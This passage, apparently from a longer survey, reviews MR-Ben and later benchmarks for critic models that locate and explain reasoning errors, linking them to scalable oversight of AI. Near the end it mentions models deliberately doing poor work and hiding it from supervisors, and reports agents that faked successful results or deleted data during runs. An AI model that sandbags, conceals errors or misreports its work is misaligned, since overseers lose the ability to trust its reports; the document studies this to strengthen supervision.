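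Researchers also disagree somewhat about the word "meta-reasoning". Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, class MR-Ben as a test of ordinary error detection. They define metacognition as a model's awareness of its own mistakes as it reasons, and look for it in internal signals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to the words it is writing. The disagreement is mostly about terms, but it shows a limit of the benchmark. A model could be good at finding errors in another model's solution but poor at noticing them in its own as it reasons.

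### Do the parts of the score agree?

The table shows some of the 12 models for which Zeng and colleagues published all three parts of the score, with the MCC again multiplied by 100.

| Model | MCC of verdicts | First errors located | Errors explained | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 52.9 | 41.6% | 38.0% | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-236B | 44.7 | 31.3% | 23.7% | 30.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 39.1 | 16.9% | 12.7% | 19.2 |
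| Mistral-Large | 33.3 | 21.3% | 15.3% | 21.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 27.1 | 9.5% | 6.4% | 11.5 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 21.1 | 13.8% | 7.2% | 11.9 |
| Deepseek-Coder-7B | 7.5 | 20.1% | 5.4% | 10.2 |

The 12 models rank in much the same order on verdicts as on explanations, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The correlation between verdicts and locating the first error is only about 0.63, largely because Deepseek-Coder-7B located more first errors than Llama3-70B despite its poor verdicts.

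Deepseek-Coder-7B correctly explained only 27% of the errors it located, compared with 76% for Llama3-70B. This suggests that Deepseek-Coder-7B was often guessing.

Llama3-70B, by contrast, accepted many solutions whose errors it could have found. This affects its ranking against Mistral-Large, which had the higher MR-Score but was less accurate at judging whether solutions were correct. Llama3-70B would have been the better choice for someone who only needed to know which solutions to trust.

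## Critic models, later error-finding tests and the supervision of AI

### Why supervision needs error-finding

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot reliably check unaided. One such method uses a critic model, which points out faults in another model's output. Someone who can't judge a 40-step proof may still see that step 12 divides by zero once a critic points it out. The person then has much less to check, provided the critic identifies the right step and gives a correct reason. A process reward model gives a human reviewer less information because it only scores each step.

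Zeng and colleagues presented MR-Ben mainly as a test of reasoning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team at Alibaba, explicitly linked their mathematics benchmark, *ProcessBench*, to supervision, arguing that scalable oversight will need models that can find reasoning errors automatically.

### An early critic for code

OpenAI had already tested whether a critic model could help people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review short pieces of code, mostly Python, written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, aiming for ones that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts, and described each bug. The contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rank highly.

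CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers reported a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques produced more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer false claims than CriticGPT's own reviews. They did not find more bugs than CriticGPT alone, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing false claims.

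CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Second raters working without critiques marked down 6% of "flawless" answers. These rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Critiques may also inflate the 24% by persuading raters that small faults are serious.

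McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help produce a better model, because the experiment would have been too expensive.

### ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems for 400 of the solutions come from GSM8K. Another 1,000 solutions each are for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and the last two sets include Olympiad-level problems. The model being tested gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. It doesn't have to explain the error, so a program can score every answer and the benchmark can also test process reward models.

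The score is F1, the measure that Pisano and Navigli later applied to MR-Ben.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions. Even they hesitated over the harder problems, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The first three experts agreed on only 48% of the wrong Omni-MATH solutions that the researchers kept. Experts with reference solutions often disagreed about where a solution went wrong, which gives some idea of how hard unaided supervision would be.

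The labels also show that checking only final answers misses errors in reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 19% on MATH, 32% on OlympiadBench and 52% on Omni-MATH.

The table gives F1 scores for some of the models tested. A "prompted critic" is a language model that the researchers simply asked to find the error.

| Model | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
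|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted critic | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted critic | 36.5 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prompted critic | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
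| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that existing process reward models typically do worse than prompted critics. That is true of the best critics, but those were mostly much larger models. The process reward models had at most 8 billion parameters and generally beat prompted critics of about the same size. In the cleanest comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.9 as a prompted critic and 56.5 after the researchers fine-tuned it on PRM800K's human labels.

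The source of the training labels probably matters a lot. Math-Shepherd labelled each step automatically, by estimating how often a model continuing from that step would reach the right answer. A wrong step can get a good label because models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. This happens more on hard problems, where the existing process reward models did worst.

### Errors by stronger models

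By the end of 2025, critics had to check much better solutions. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent Olympiad-level problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps of 200 proofs. Most of the problems have no short final answer, so a critic can't pass by knowing the answer. The experts also rejected steps without enough justification and any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

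GPT-5 had the highest F1 score for finding the first error, 69.7, compared with 52.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 on this test. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The weakest critics approved nearly every step.

A critic's respectable score on older models' errors is therefore weak evidence of how well it will find newer models' errors. Hard2Verify has both harder problems and stronger solution writers, so these drops don't show how much each contributes. But a comparison within the benchmark suggests that the writer matters. The three models that wrote the proofs also graded them, and all found errors more easily in those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest writer.

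Pandit and colleagues also argue that checking is easier than solving, because models usually labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. That is a low standard, since a critic could match the writer's share by approving every step. A higher share shows only that the critic flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

The way developers use a critic can greatly affect how well it finds errors. When Pandit and colleagues had critics label every step and took the first one marked wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, though several weaker models' scores fell. Letting a critic reason for longer also helped, but taking a majority vote among many quick answers from the same model did not. Combining different models may work better. Amazon's AGI group reported in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) that a panel of open models that deliberated before reaching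 a verdict found reasoning faults better than single leading models from Anthropic and Google.

### Checking the reasons

VerifierBench, which Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented in *AdvancedMathBench*, is the later test closest to MR-Ben in its demands. It has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. A critic must judge whether each proof is valid, locate any errors and explain its verdict. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, grades the explanation by comparing it with an expert's. Its grades agreed with those of human graders 96.7% of the time.

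The experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof is often harmless and the fatal one comes later. This method avoids a problem in MR-Ben, whose annotators sometimes marked a solution wrong because of an error that had no effect on the answer.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
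|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Across all 11 models, the average share of invalid proofs rejected fell by 12 percentage points when only rejections with sound reasons counted. This is good evidence for MR-Ben's decision to score explanations. The percentages are probably lower than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs that an automatic checker had judged inconsistently. Newer models may also do better.

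The results help answer the earlier question of whether grading is a separate skill from solving. On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they tended to reject more valid proofs too, so the correlation between proof-writing and the overall grading score was only 0.21. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's wrong rejections were for trivial faults, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation.

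Rewarding sound reasons may also produce better critics. Kong and colleagues trained two versions of a critic, one rewarded only for its verdicts and the other for its reasons as well. The version rewarded for its reasons rejected 72% of invalid proofs, while the other rejected 67%. Both accepted about the same share of valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference could be due to chance.

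*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a second model to check whether a critic's complaints about a proof were justified, then using that model's scores to train the critic. The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy at scoring proofs stayed the same. A test of the critic's proof scores alone would have missed this improvement. However, the second model both supplied the training signal and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from the critic learning to write analyses that this model rates highly, whether or not they are better.

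### Longer tasks, images and medicine

Outside coding, MR-Ben's solutions usually have five or six steps. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, may need dozens or hundreds of steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAVERSE, a benchmark built from 1,423 agent runs in software repair, terminal use and biological data analysis. The software repair and terminal runs average about 30 steps.

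Of the six leading models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at locating the first mistake in failed software repair runs, at 27%, and GPT-5.5 was best in failed terminal use runs, at 32%. GPT-5.5 reached 63% on the shorter biology runs, but only 38 of those had failed. Similarly, *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test using agents with software tools, found that accuracy at locating first errors was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs.

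An approximate location can still help a human reviewer. In software repair, GPT-5.5 named exactly the right step in 22% of failed runs but came within three steps in 49%. In long runs, the first error may not decide the outcome. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs they studied.

They also trained a small critic, called Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs. To test it, they had it rate several attempts at the same task and kept the one it rated most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, chose the attempt instead, the success rate was 84.3%.

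The gain was much smaller on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for single attempts by Gemini 3.5 Flash, a difference of about six tasks. Scout was trained mostly on runs from terminal tasks, which probably explains why it helped more on those. The experiment used only Scout's overall verdict on each attempt, so it doesn't show that knowing where an error occurred helped.

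*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends error-finding tests to problems with images. It uses illustrated questions on science, mathematics and common sense, with errors that GPT-4o inserted into correct solutions. Of the 12 models tested, InternVL2.5-38B was the best at finding the first error, scoring 55.3, compared with 9.1 for random scoring. But it scored 28.2 at identifying every error, below the 50 for random scoring. MPBench doesn't test whether models can explain the errors, and errors that a model inserts on request may differ from those it makes naturally.

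Real medical decisions are a harder test of subject knowledge than MR-Ben's exam questions. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two physicians label 305 statements that a small model wrote to justify its recommendations in 40 real clinical cases. Language models acting as judges caught only 4% to 41% of the problematic statements. Some of the misses may be due to strict labeling, since the researchers counted partly true and inconclusive statements as problematic.

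Only 15% of MR-Ben's items are mathematics, so Kohli and colleagues are unfair to it when they describe it and similar benchmarks as drawing largely on maths-heavy sources. A better criticism is that most of its questions have one right answer, while a doctor often has to weigh several plausible options with incomplete evidence.

### What a high MR-Ben score would show

A critic with a high MR-Ben score could locate and explain errors in seven subjects. The score would be useful evidence because a critic can reach a correct verdict for a bad reason, and one trained on mathematics may fail in biology. The critic's explanation would also give a human reviewer a specific claim to check.

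The errors in MR-Ben are unintentional mistakes by GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium, all much weaker than current models. Supervisors will need critics that catch errors by models at least as strong as the critic. The steep drops in critics' performance on Hard2Verify show that success at finding weaker models' errors can be a poor predictor of this ability.

MR-Ben's annotators had answer keys, which makes the labels more reliable but restricts the test to questions people can already answer. ProcessBench has the same limit. Nobody can produce trustworthy labels for work that no expert can check, so developers would have to assume that a critic's skill carries over from easier problems.

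Models may also hide errors, for example by doing poor work on purpose and trying to keep their supervisors from noticing. The models that wrote MR-Ben's solutions had no reason to conceal anything. CriticGPT's inserted bugs come closer to this problem because contractors designed them to escape a critic, but they were human-written bugs in short programs. Rahman and colleagues found agents that faked successful results, and others that deleted data during runs that still counted as successes. A test that includes such cases would be more informative about supervision than MR-Ben.

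A critic that overlooks an unintentional mistake, such as an inverted ratio in a chemistry solution, will probably also overlook a subtler error that another model has tried to hide. If so, MR-Ben is useful as a minimum requirement, though passing it wouldn't show that a critic is ready to supervise a stronger model.

This is a good argument, but a low total score shouldn't rule out a critic for every purpose. The model may have answered in the wrong format, or it may specialize in code and lack medical knowledge. Process reward models can't explain errors, yet they can still help choose among solutions. The argument is strongest when a critic gives usable answers but misses errors in the subject it is supposed to check.
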